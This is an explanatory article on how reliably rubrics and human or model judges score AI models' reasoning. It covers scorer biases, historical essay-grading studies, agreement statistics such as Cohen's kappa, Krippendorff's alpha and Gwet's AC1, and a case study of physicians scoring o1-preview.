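# How reliably rubrics score the quality of AI models' reasoning, and why scorers disagree about reasoning depth

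## Rubrics, anchors and the errors scorers make

A rubric is a scoring guide that lists the qualities a piece of work should have and describes what earns each score. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and researchers now use them to score the text that AI language models produce, including the reasoning a model writes out before answering. The scorer may be a person or another language model, usually called a model judge.

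Rubrics are most useful where no program can check the result and scoring takes judgement, such as deciding whether an argument is clear or fair to the evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe rubric-based model judges as indispensable for such work in *Autorubric*. Developers also use rubric scores as rewards when they train models, so training can pass quirks in the scoring on to the model.

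Rubrics describe what each score means so that different scorers will give the same response the same score. Scorers often disagree anyway, and they tend to disagree more about a quality like depth of reasoning than about factual correctness. Rao and Callison-Burch built a set of 100 chatbot conversations with reference scores for six qualities, then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score them. It matched the reference 87% of the time on factual accuracy, but only 38 to 58% of the time on satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness and specificity, though it was usually within one level. Part of that gap exists because factual accuracy was a yes/no question, and a scale with more levels offers more ways to miss. We can't tell from these figures how much of the rest comes from the qualities themselves.

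### What the scorer reads

Suppose a clinic starts sending patients text reminders and missed appointments drop. The manager asks a language model whether the reminders caused the drop. The model reasons in four linked steps: the reminders began in March; missed appointments dropped from April; many patients had been missing appointments because they forgot; a reminder on the day prevents forgetting. It concludes that the reminders caused the drop, without considering a rival explanation such as a new charge for missed appointments or a dip that happens every spring.

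A scorer could read the final answer alone, the reasoning trace (the written steps a model produces before or with its answer), or both. Scorers who read different texts can disagree even when they use the same rubric. If the model had raised the seasonal dip in its trace, dismissed it, and left it out of the answer, only a scorer who read the trace would see that the model had considered an alternative. The answer and the trace can also differ in quality. "Yes" may be the right answer to the manager's question even though the four steps don't establish it.

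A scorer who reads the trace can judge the written reasoning but can't see the process that produced the answer. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the explanations model judges give for their scores are rationalisations after the fact, and the same worry applies when a model explains its views on clinics.

### The parts of a rubric

ASCD's *Are Grades Reliable?*, a guide for teachers, divides a rubric into criteria and descriptions of performance at each level. Scoring AI output requires slightly more specific terms. A dimension is one quality that the scorer judges separately, such as correctness, coherence or reasoning depth. A graded scale is a set of ordered levels for a dimension, often 1 to 5. An anchor defines what a level means, and a weight sets how much the dimension counts towards the total.

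Suppose two scorers, Ruth and Omar, rate the clinic answer on a scale for reasoning depth with only three anchors: 1 is "superficial", 3 is "some depth" and 5 is "deep". Ruth takes depth to mean length of argument, so she counts four connected steps and gives a 4. Omar looks for rival explanations that the answer weighs, finds none, and gives a 2. Neither has been careless or broken a rule, because the rubric has no rule for choosing between their readings. It also has no descriptions for levels 2 and 4. Their disagreement is an example of interpretive variation, which arises when scorers read the same dimension or anchor differently.

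If the rubric had asked for one overall score, a 4 from Ruth and a 3 from Omar would not have shown that they disagreed about depth. Specialists call a single overall score holistic and a set of separate scores analytic, and examiners have argued about the two for most of a century. *Holistic Scoring of Written Discourse To 1985* (Haswell and Elliot, 2019) describes a British study from around 1934 in which ten teachers marked 75 essays by general impression and a comparable 75 on separate weighted criteria. The impression marks were more spread out, and the analytic marks were more lenient. In 1949 Stephen Wiseman, an English chief examiner, favored general impression because when he marked by separate criteria, the obviously best essay did not come top. His complaint is fair, since the strengths of an argument may not simply add up, but analytic scores make it easier to see where scorers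 disagree.

Separate scores need a rule for combining them, and here the weights come in. In the simplest case, with positive weights only, Rao and Callison-Burch compute a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $v_i$ is the score on dimension $i$, converted to run from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is its weight. Say Ruth and Omar agree that the clinic answer deserves 5 for factual accuracy and 4 for clarity, which convert to 1 and 0.75. Ruth's 4 for depth converts to 0.75 and Omar's 2 to 0.25. With equal weights the totals are 0.83 and 0.67. Double the weight on depth, as someone who cares about reasoning might well do, and they become 0.81 and 0.56. The more a rubric's designer values the contested dimension, the more the total depends on who did the scoring.

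A verbal anchor describes a level in words, as "some depth" tries to, while the other kind of anchor is a sample answer that stands for the level. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a scale of sample answers in 1911, in *A Scale For Measuring the Merit Of English Writing*. Its specimens would rise in equal steps from near-gibberish to the best writing known, and would measure prose roughly as inches measure length. A marker would place a new essay on the scale by comparing it with the specimens. The equivalent for a model judge is a handful of worked examples in its instructions, each with the correct score.

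A sample answer shows scorers details that a phrase leaves out, but not which of its features earned the score. Suppose two scorers, Ruth and Omar, see a sample "deep" answer that runs to 600 words and weighs three rival causes. Ruth will notice the length, Omar will notice the three causes, and each will take the sample as support for their own view of depth. A more useful pair of samples would separate length from the weighing of causes, with a short answer that weighs rival causes marked 5 and a long one that weighs none marked 2.

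Some rubrics replace levels with yes/no criteria, which are single requirements that a response either meets or does not. "Names at least one other possible cause of the fall" would settle the clinic case. But many yes/no criteria still require interpretation. Rao and Callison-Burch had two model judges check research reports against 931 such criteria, and the judges disagreed on 27.9% of those that asked for critical analysis, compared with 14 to 15% of those about enumeration or depth. So asking about depth doesn't necessarily make scorers disagree more. Perhaps disagreement depends on how much of the standard the scorer has to supply.

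### How scores go wrong

Ruth and Omar might have differed simply because Omar is strict. Severity is a scorer's tendency to give lower scores than others across all responses, and leniency is the tendency to give higher ones. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) gives the example of two judges, one of whose 3s is closer to the other's 5. An anchor is supposed to replace each scorer's own standard with a shared one. "Some depth" can't do that, because each scorer has their own idea of how much "some" is. Model judges can be severe or lenient too. In the test on 100 chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash scored on average 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

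Consistent severity is easy to correct because it doesn't change the ranking of responses. An exam board that knows a marker scores two points low can add two points back. This correction doesn't work when scorers interpret the rubric differently. If Ruth and Omar both scored a three-sentence reply that weighs three rival causes, Omar would again score it lower if he were only stricter. But if they interpret depth differently, the order reverses, with perhaps a 2 from Ruth and a 4 from Omar, and no adjustment to either scorer's average will reconcile their scores.

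Other scorers avoid the ends of the scale, a habit known as central tendency. "Superficial" sounds like an insult and "deep" like high praise, so a cautious scorer gives the clinic answer a 3, and most other answers too. Good anchors make the end levels reachable by describing an ordinary response that deserves a 1 or a 5, while superlatives make those levels harder to reach. Rao and Callison-Burch say that model judges can also cluster their scores at a single level, often the 3 on a five-point scale, but the judge in their own test favoured the extremes, so models don't always do this.

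Researchers can also forbid the habit. In a 1950 study of essays by Foreign Service candidates, Ann Coward of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, required her holistic readers to use every level of a ten-point scale and to give scores near the middle most often. Haswell and Elliot object that the candidates were probably verbally skilled and bunched towards the top, so the instruction imposed a distribution of scores that may not have matched the quality of the essays.

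In the halo effect, an overall impression, or the score for one dimension, influences the scores for others. The clinic answer is tidy, fluent and correct about dates, and a scorer who likes it for those qualities may also judge its reasoning to be deep. Early studies of school marking found a similar effect. Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues (2016), in *A Century of Grading Research*, cite a 1935 re-analysis of 175 children's compositions in which errors of format and usage affected teachers' grades more than the quality of ideas did. The concern is greater for holistic scoring. Critics had charged that hurried readers settle on a score from their first impression and never revise it, a claim Gardiner (2004) set out to test in *The Impact of Essay Features on Initial Impressions*.

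An anchor guards against the halo effect by naming evidence that belongs to only one dimension. Fluent writing is more likely to raise a depth score when the anchor says "some depth" than when it says "weighs at least one rival cause". Rao and Callison-Burch go further by giving the model judge each criterion in a separate request, so it can't see its verdict on clarity while it scores depth, though it still sees the same fluent text. Closely matched scores for clarity and depth don't prove a halo effect, because people and models who reason well may also write well.

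The order in which scorers read answers affects their judgments. The clinic answer looks thin right after a brilliant answer and thoughtful after three poor ones. Sample answers ought to help by giving the scorer a fixed point of comparison, but a human scorer who studied them that morning may remember them less well than the brilliant answer read a minute ago. Many model judges are also sensitive to the order in which options are listed, so putting "deep" first or last can change how often they choose it. Rao and Callison-Burch shuffle the options and attach a numerical value to each, so that position carries no information. If most of the worked examples have the verdict "met", a judge may learn that "met" is the usual answer, so the toolkit balances the verdicts.

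Length can also raise a score when nothing in the rubric rewards it, because a scorer who means to judge something else may favour the longer text. This length effect differs from what Ruth does. She rewards a longer argument on purpose because she thinks that is what depth means, and she would be right under a rubric that defined depth as the number of connected steps. Contrasting samples that are short but deep are the natural remedy for the length effect, while a rubric whose top samples all happen to be long will teach scorers to favour length. Model judges may also be poor at noticing excess. In the chatbot test, the judge caught 70% of the overly brief answers but 14% of the overly long ones.

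Finally, scorers make random errors, such as skipping a line, losing concentration when tired, or judging a borderline case one way when they could have judged it the other. These errors show up when one scorer marks the same work twice. The Spectator (1936), reporting on British investigations of examinations, described examiners who marked papers a second time and changed their verdict of failure, pass or credit in 92 cases out of 210. One mark changed by as much as 30. A model judge can also give the same response a different score when it is run again. Clear anchors reduce the number of borderline cases but can't stop a scorer from misreading a sentence, so the usual remedy is to average several scores. Averaging works because some random errors raise the score and others lower it, but it would not remove a length effect that all the scorers share.

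### Reliability and validity

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with measuring abilities and traits, has a compact way to write all this. In what Meadows and Billington call its most common theory, an observed score $X$ is the sum of a true score $T$ and an error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

The theory assumes that $E$ is random, so it averages out over many scorings. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences among the responses. It is high when two scorers repeatedly give consistent scores to the same set of responses, and statisticians have several coefficients for measuring it.

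Validity, unlike reliability, concerns how far a score supports the claim that someone makes from it, such as that a model reasons deeply. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. Reliability analysis can't detect a systematic bias like this because it only measures whether readings repeat.

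If Omar learns to score as Ruth does, both give the clinic answer a 4 and agree on every later answer, so reliability rises sharply. But if the manager takes the 4 to mean that the model considered other explanations for the fall, she is still mistaken, and the score is now more convincing because two independent people gave it. In the notation above, their shared reading of depth has become part of $T$, so no amount of rescoring will reveal it.

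The dependence also runs in the other direction, though it is easy to overstate. Stanford AIMS Lab holds that a procedure that gives a different result every time can't be measuring anything about the model. That is right when the differences are random noise. But Ruth and Omar may each score consistently, and their scores disagree because they are measuring two different things under the same name.

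### Two experiments on school essays

Research on disagreement between scorers began long before AI. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth separated chance errors in examination marks from personal differences among examiners, as Brookhart and colleagues recount. A 1912 study made the problem famous. Two American researchers, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott, sent the same two high-school English papers to 200 teachers, asked for marks out of 100, and analysed 142 replies. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) reports that marks spanned 37 points for one paper and 44 for the other. The pupil's own teacher had passed one of the papers, but 22 of the other teachers failed it.

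Accounts of the study disagree on the number of teachers. ASCD's *The Case Against Percentage Grades* gives 147, but 142 looks right. Brookhart and colleagues give 142, and so does the breakdown Brimi takes from the original study, with 51 teachers at schools where the pass mark was 70 and 91 at schools where it was 75.

The ranges also overstate the typical disagreement, because a range depends on the two most extreme markers out of 142. Starch and Elliott's probable errors, the distance from the centre within which half the marks should fall, were only 4.0 and 4.8 points. Starch and Elliott later found larger errors where one might expect smaller ones, 7.5 points among 138 mathematics teachers marking a geometry paper and 7.7 among 122 history teachers. They suspected that some of the mathematics teachers had marked down the paper's poor appearance while others ignored it. The mathematics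 teachers were simply to ["grade them"], so their instructions didn't rule out either approach.

A century later Brimi repeated the exercise in a single school district, with teachers who had at least 16 hours of training in a scheme of named writing traits. The 73 who marked the same essay gave it scores from 50 to 96 out of 100. This isn't a clean test of rubrics, because the teachers devised their own point schemes, some ignored the request to do so, and the essay argued for banning abortion. Brookhart and colleagues found three early studies that contradicted the general verdict that grading was unreliable, including one from 1930 in which the typical English teacher's marks correlated at .917 with the average mark for each paper.

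Marks on a single paper can't distinguish a strict teacher from one with unusual priorities, so each teacher has to mark several. In 1913, Starch used ten instructors' marks on ten university freshmen's exams to estimate how much each source of disagreement contributed to a probable error of 5.4 points. Differences in severity contributed 1.0 point, inability to distinguish papers of nearly equal merit contributed 2.2, and differences in the value teachers placed on elements such as content and form contributed 2.1. The figures are rough because there were so few instructors, but they suggest that differences in what teachers valued contributed about twice as much as differences in severity.

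Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, saw hints of a pattern in those differences in values among 20 readers of 38 essays, though they allowed that the groupings might be chance. In a larger ETS study, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) gave 300 papers by college freshmen to 53 readers from six fields: English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. They provided no rubric because they wanted to see how people graded when left alone. On a nine-grade scale, 94% of the papers received at least seven different grades, and none received fewer than five different grades.

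The researchers then correlated every reader's grades with every other reader's. The median correlation was .31, so for a typical pair, one reader's grades accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the other's. The readers were ranking the papers differently. Differences in severity can't explain so low a correlation, because it wouldn't change if one reader marked every paper two grades lower.

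The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for clusters in a table of correlations, to find groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together. They found five groups, which they called "schools of thought", and used the readers' comments to work out what each cared about: ideas, form, flavour, mechanics or wording. The schools explained only part of the disagreement, because more than half the variability in grades was random or peculiar to a single reader.

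Diederich and colleagues also reported a substantial core of agreement on the general merit of the papers. Haswell and Elliot point to an appendix table in which the schools' own correlations reduce to one underlying factor, which they take as support for the single holistic score. The single factor also means that readers who prized ideas and readers who prized mechanics agreed to some extent about which papers were good.

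## How agreement between scorers is measured

A correlation, like the .31 between typical readers of the freshman papers, does not reflect differences in severity, so it is a poor guide for anyone who has to use the scores without adjustment. If a developer releases a model only when its answers average 4 for depth, the decision may depend on whether Ruth or Omar did the scoring. Statisticians have several other measures of agreement, which can indicate very different levels of agreement for the same scores.

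### Running a reliability study

Inter-rater reliability is the consistency between different scorers. Suppose a team measures it for Ruth and Omar using 100 answers to questions like the clinic manager's.

The team first chooses answers to score, which should cover the range of quality the rubric will be used on, because a sample of only excellent answers can't show whether scorers can tell good from poor. Random selection stops the team from picking easy cases. *Categorisation of lumbar spine MRI referrals in Denmark*, which tested whether five raters agreed about which scans met the guidelines, used 50 referrals drawn at random from 1,000. But if shallow answers are rare, a random sample may contain hardly any, and the team may need to add some. Scorers agree easily on a sample full of very poor and very good answers, so the measured agreement applies to the mixture the team chose, which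 may not be the mixture a model produces.

Measured agreement also depends on who the scorers are. Two people who wrote the rubric together will probably agree more than two strangers who have just read it. QAREL, a checklist for judging reliability studies, includes questions about whether the samples of subjects and raters were each representative.

Ruth and Omar then score separately, without seeing each other's scores or anything that reveals which model wrote an answer. In the Danish study, raters saw only the tentative diagnosis, the date and the text of the referral.

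Scorers must also score some of the same answers. If Ruth scores 50 answers and Omar scores the other 50, a low average from Omar could mean that he is strict or that his answers were worse. Scoring everything twice doubles the work, so many teams have only some answers scored by more than one person. They can also slip in repeated answers to check self-consistency, which is how closely a scorer's second scores match their first. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators who saw the same question twice gave the same score 82% of the time on average. Agreement between annotators was highest for completeness and lowest for adherence to scope, a difference that a single figure for the whole rubric would have hidden.

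The team calculates agreement before Ruth and Omar discuss anything, because scores that two people have reconciled will always agree. Discussion is still a sensible way to settle on final scores. The two annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of the harms people attribute to AI on social media, first judged items independently, and the reported agreement comes from that stage. They then resolved their differences to make a reference set for testing models.

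If a team keeps testing its scorers until they pass an agreement threshold, the final result is partly luck. Conry-Murray et al. used simulations to show that this inflates Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement. Adding a category for missing data can also inflate kappa.

Finally, the team attaches a confidence interval, since another 100 answers would have given a somewhat different result. In a common method called the bootstrap, a computer draws 100 answers at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the agreement. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of results. If several answers respond to the same question, the computer should draw whole questions with all their answers instead, because those answers probably share the same difficulties. Small studies give wide intervals. *The reliability of a quality appraisal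 tool for studies of diagnostic reliability* reports that when reviewers applied QAREL to 30 studies, kappa for the item about representative subjects was 0.27, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.42.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of answers to which two scorers give the same score. Suppose Ruth and Omar judge the same 100 answers as "deep" or "not deep". Both call 40 deep and both call 30 not deep. Ruth alone calls another 20 deep, and Omar alone calls the remaining 10 deep. They agree on 70 answers, so percent agreement is 70%.

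Percent agreement is easy to understand, but scorers would agree some of the time by chance. Won, Kook and Jo (2026), in *Think Like a Doctor*, asked three physicians which of two simulated patients had given the more realistic reply, with "comparable" as a third option. They report that two of the three physicians reached a consensus in 70% of cases, but if three people choose at random among three options, at least two of them will match 78% of the time.

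Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what scorers would reach by chance, given how often each uses each score. The best-known measure of it for two scorers is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Ruth calls 60 of the 100 answers deep and Omar calls 50 deep. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would say "deep" for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the answers and both would say "not deep" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and

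$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

Ruth and Omar achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is a kappa of 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

The baseline is the agreement that two scorers would reach if they used each verdict as often as Ruth and Omar do, but their verdicts on a given answer were unrelated. Calling this "chance" agreement is slightly misleading, because it doesn't mean that Ruth is guessing.

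An approximate standard error for kappa is

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{p_o(1-p_o)/n}}{1-p_e}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses. For Ruth and Omar this is 0.09, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.58. So even 100 answers leave a good deal of doubt.

### Graded scales and larger groups of scorers

Ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. That wastes information on a graded scale. Weighted kappa attaches a penalty to each disagreement according to its size:

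$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the share of responses that got level $i$ from one scorer and level $j$ from the other, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty. Linear weights use the distance between the levels, and quadratic weights use its square.

Suppose Ruth and Omar score 100 answers on three levels, and each gives 31 answers a 1, 38 a 2 and 31 a 3. They agree on 72. Unweighted kappa is 0.58 regardless of how far apart their scores are on the other 28. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.77 if those 28 disagreements are all one level apart, but 0.10 if they are all two levels apart. Linear-weighted kappa is 0.67 in the first case and 0.35 in the second.

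*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), which rates 89 AI models for analysing maps and satellite data, found its largest disagreements on access and deployment. All of them were between levels 2 and 3, and quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.912. This suggests that the boundary between those two levels was unclear, more than that the scorers disagreed about the dimension itself. The choice of weights is still a judgement, and quadratic weights penalise small disagreements only lightly, so a weighted kappa means little unless the researchers say which weights they used.

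For more than two scorers, Fleiss's kappa averages agreement over all the pairs. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends it for messy data because it works with any number of scorers, with graded or ungraded scales, and when some scores are missing. It compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

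Alpha estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled scores, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each scorer's own totals. Kappa can therefore be higher when one scorer is consistently more generous, even if the scorers agree just as often. Suppose Ruth and Omar agree that 45 answers are deep and 15 are not, but disagree on the other 40. If each calls 20 of those deep, kappa is 0.12. If Ruth calls all 40 deep, kappa is 0.25. Alpha is 0.13 in both cases. One can defend the higher kappa because a consistent difference in severity is easier to correct than a scattered one, but that doesn't help someone who uses the scores uncorrected.

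The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, estimates reliability from numerical scores, and it comes in several versions. Write $\sigma^2_r$ for the variance among responses, $\sigma^2_s$ for the variance among scorers' severities, and $\sigma^2_e$ for everything else. Then for a single scorer:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_r}{\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_e} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_r}{\sigma^2_r + \sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_e}$$

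The consistency version ignores severity. If Omar always scores exactly one level below Ruth, it equals 1, even though they never give the same score. It is the right choice when the same scorers judge every model and only the ranking matters. The absolute-agreement version counts severity as error, which is right when a score has to clear a fixed bar or when different scorers judge different models. (Splitting the variance further, to find where a disagreement starts, takes a different design.)

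Researchers must also decide whether they want the reliability of one scorer or of an average. For the average of $k$ scorers, they divide $\sigma^2_s$ and $\sigma^2_e$ by $k$. If the variances are 1 for responses, 0.5 for severity and 0.5 for the rest, absolute agreement is 0.50 for one scorer and 0.80 for the average of four. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a shortcut, the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average from the reliability $\rho$ of one score:

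$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), people graded AI responses from 0 to 4. Krippendorff's alpha for one person's grade was 0.571, with an interval of 0.535 to 0.604, while the ICC for a panel's average grade was 0.802. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts 0.80 for three scorers when the single-scorer figure is 0.571, so the panel figure is higher because of averaging, not because the scorers were better. The panel figure suits the study, which bases its analyses on panel averages and majority verdicts, but a developer who copied the rubric and hired one scorer should expect about 0.57. A panel's average can also be very repeatable even if its scorers interpret depth in two different ways.

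### When nearly every answer gets the same score

Ruth and Omar next score 100 answers from a much better model. They both call 88 deep and both call 2 not deep. Ruth alone calls 5 deep, and Omar alone calls another 5 deep. Their agreement has risen from 0.70 to 0.90, but kappa has fallen from 0.40 to about 0.23.

This happens because Ruth and Omar now each rate 93 out of 100 answers "deep", which raises the agreement expected by chance. Two scorers working independently at the same rates would agree on 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87 of the answers. Agreement can exceed that level by at most 0.13, and Ruth and Omar exceeded it by 0.03. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox or the prevalence effect.

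Kappa also becomes unstable. The scorers agreed that two answers were shallow. If they had instead agreed that one of those was deep, agreement would still be 0.90, but kappa would fall from 0.23 to 0.11. The approximate 95% interval around 0.23 runs from −0.22 to 0.68, so the study's estimate of kappa is very imprecise.

If Omar gives every answer the same verdict, observed agreement equals chance agreement and kappa is exactly 0, even if Ruth agrees with him on almost every answer. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and all 14 for another, and the reported kappa was 0.00 both times. When agreement is perfect, the formula gives 1, or zero divided by zero if every score is identical, so the second 0.00 must stand in for an undefined value. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators graded legal reasoning that a model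 had extracted from court rulings. Both gave every issue a 5 on one dimension, and the paper treats kappa for that dimension as undefined. Their citation counts were well spread out, and linear-weighted kappa for those was 0.91.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different baseline. For two verdicts, his coefficient AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but sets

$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the average share of responses that the scorers call deep. Kappa's baseline rises as verdicts become one-sided, while Gwet's falls, on the reasoning that scorers who nearly always say "deep" are seldom guessing. For the better model, $\pi$ is 0.93 and chance agreement is 0.13 where kappa had 0.87. A related coefficient, AC2, does the same job for graded scales.

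| | Mixed answers | Mostly deep answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both deep / both not deep / split | 40 / 30 / 30 | 88 / 2 / 10 |
| Percent agreement | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

Kappa and AC1 are nearly equal for the mixed answers but far apart for the lopsided ones, where one answer is much more common than the other. Real studies show the same pattern. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, people judged responses complete only 11.8% of the time, and for these completeness judgments kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846.

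Researchers disagree about how to measure agreement when categories are unbalanced. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, states that AC1 tends to be more stable in this case. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are unbalanced by design, and reports measures including raw agreement and AC1. By contrast, *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) uses kappa even though its three model judges nearly always answered "false" when asked whether a medical response contained a certain kind of advice. It interprets the low kappa as a sign that the judges didn't agree on which responses were the exceptions.

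That reading is partly right. In the lopsided example, 12 answers were called shallow by Ruth, Omar or both, and the two agreed on only 2 of them. If the goal is to find shallow answers, their scores are not reliable enough, and an AC1 of 0.89 would be misleading. If the goal is to estimate the share of answers that are deep, they do well, since both say 93%. No coefficient can serve both purposes. It is safer to publish the counts, or at least raw agreement beside the corrected figure, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does. It would be better still for the team to find more shallow answers, because two shared examples are too few to show whether the scorers recognise shallowness.

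When kappa is low, AC1 is sometimes low too. In the comparison of simulated patients, Fleiss's kappa was near zero, which Won and colleagues attribute partly to skewed labels, but AC1 was only 0.06. It rose to 0.48 on cases where the physicians made definite judgments within their area of confidence. Won and colleagues conclude that the physicians were unsure outside their specialties rather than in fundamental disagreement. That may be right, but removing doubtful cases is likely to raise agreement in any dataset.

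### What counts as good agreement

Many papers describe their coefficients in words. In the most popular scheme, published in 1977, J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch called kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Mary McHugh proposed a stricter scheme, in which 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak" and 0.60 to 0.79 is "moderate". A kappa of 0.70 is therefore "substantial" under Landis and Koch's scheme but only "moderate" under McHugh's. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how clinicians read blood-flow traces, uses both schemes.

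*Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that Landis and Koch themselves called these boundaries arbitrary. Other coefficients have their own conventions. Klaus Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.800 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.800. The single grades in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* fail that standard, but the panel averages from the same people count as "good" on a common scale for the ICC.

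The labels also don't account for factors other than the scorers that affect a coefficient, such as how varied the responses are, how many levels the scale has, and which weights the researchers chose. Landis and Koch's scale labels both the kappa of 0.40 on the mixed answers and the 0.23 on the mostly deep ones "fair", although the scorers agreed on "not deep" for 30 of the mixed answers and only 2 of the mostly deep ones. A more useful test is whether the remaining disagreement could change the decision that depends on the scores. Scores from two scorers with a kappa of 0.50 may be reliable enough to show that one model is far better than another, but not to distinguish two models of similar quality.

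### Physicians scoring o1-preview

A medical study shows most of these effects. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (*Science*, April 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues had physicians score the clinical reasoning of OpenAI's o1 models. Most of the experiments used o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and has long since superseded. An earlier preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), gives slightly different figures for agreement.

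| What two physicians scored | Preprint | *Science* |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of possible diagnoses | 120 of 143 agreed (84%), κ = 0.66 | the same |
| Test plans | 113 of 132 agreed (86%), κ = 0.28 | 113 of 130 agreed (87%), κ = 0.26 |
| Reasoning write-ups | 79 of 80 agreed (99%), κ = 0.89 | the same |
| Management cases | κ = 0.71 | the same |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | κ = 0.42 | the same |
| Emergency-room diagnoses | – | 496 of 911 agreed (54%), κ = 0.51 |

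The physicians scored independently. For most tasks, the preprint describes calculating linear-weighted kappa and settling differences through discussion or a third physician. In the emergency-room cases, the researchers disguised whether a doctor or a model had written each list of diagnoses by expanding abbreviations and cutting every list to five items. When asked to guess the source, one physician answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. But the scorers were all co-authors of the study, so they may share more assumptions than two physicians picked at random.

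Each test plan could earn 0 for unhelpful, 1 for helpful or 2 for nearly identical to what the patient's doctors had done, and 87.5% earned a 2. Brodeur and colleagues attribute the low kappa to this imbalance. AC1 comes out at about 0.85 if the final scores stand in for each physician's own. But the imbalance doesn't fully explain the low kappa. The physicians agreed that most plans were excellent, but they disagreed about 17 of the 136, and only about 17 finished below the top score, so they seem to have had trouble agreeing on which plans fell short.

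The scores for the write-ups were even more lopsided, yet kappa was 0.89. Two physicians used R-IDEA, a ten-point scale for documented clinical reasoning, and o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups. In one made-up pattern that fits these figures, both physicians gave 78 write-ups a 10 and another a 7, and they split 9 and 8 on the last, which makes linear-weighted kappa 0.89. If one physician had given a 10 instead of the 7, they would still agree on 78 of 80, but kappa would drop to 0.32. A coefficient that depends so heavily on one write-up can't show that the physicians would agree about mediocre reasoning, because they saw almost none. The 80 write-ups also came from only 20 cases, four from each, so they amount to fewer than 80 independent tests.

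The two smallest experiments provide only weak evidence about agreement. There were six landmark cases, and o1-preview's median score on them was 97%, so the kappa of 0.42 comes from a handful of nearly perfect answers. There were five management cases. In the preprint, physicians graded one response to each, and the median score was 86%. The *Science* version has three responses to each and a median score of 89%. Kappa is 0.71 in both, so that figure may still describe the original five responses. Kappa also can't be used to test allenlimd's complaint, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, that the management rubric rewards long lists.

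Physicians scoring the emergency-room cases agreed only 54% of the time, less often than scorers of the test plans, but their kappa was 0.51, about twice as high. They were rating lists of diagnoses from 0 to 5, and the lists varied much more in quality than the test plans did, so their scores were less likely to match by chance. The kappa was also almost certainly weighted to give partial credit for near misses. An unweighted kappa of 0.51 would require chance agreement of about 7%, but two scorers who use all six levels equally often would agree by chance about 17% of the time. The test-plan scores therefore look more reliable by percent agreement but less reliable by kappa.

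Brodeur and colleagues describe kappas of 0.66, 0.71 and 0.89 all as "substantial", though 0.89 counts as "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale and the other two as "moderate" on McHugh's. They use the same word for agreement on 143 lists of diagnoses, a few management cases, and 80 write-ups, 78 of which received perfect scores. Newer models will probably get more top scores on scales like these, leaving physicians even fewer poor answers on which to show that they agree.

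## How to find where the disagreement comes from

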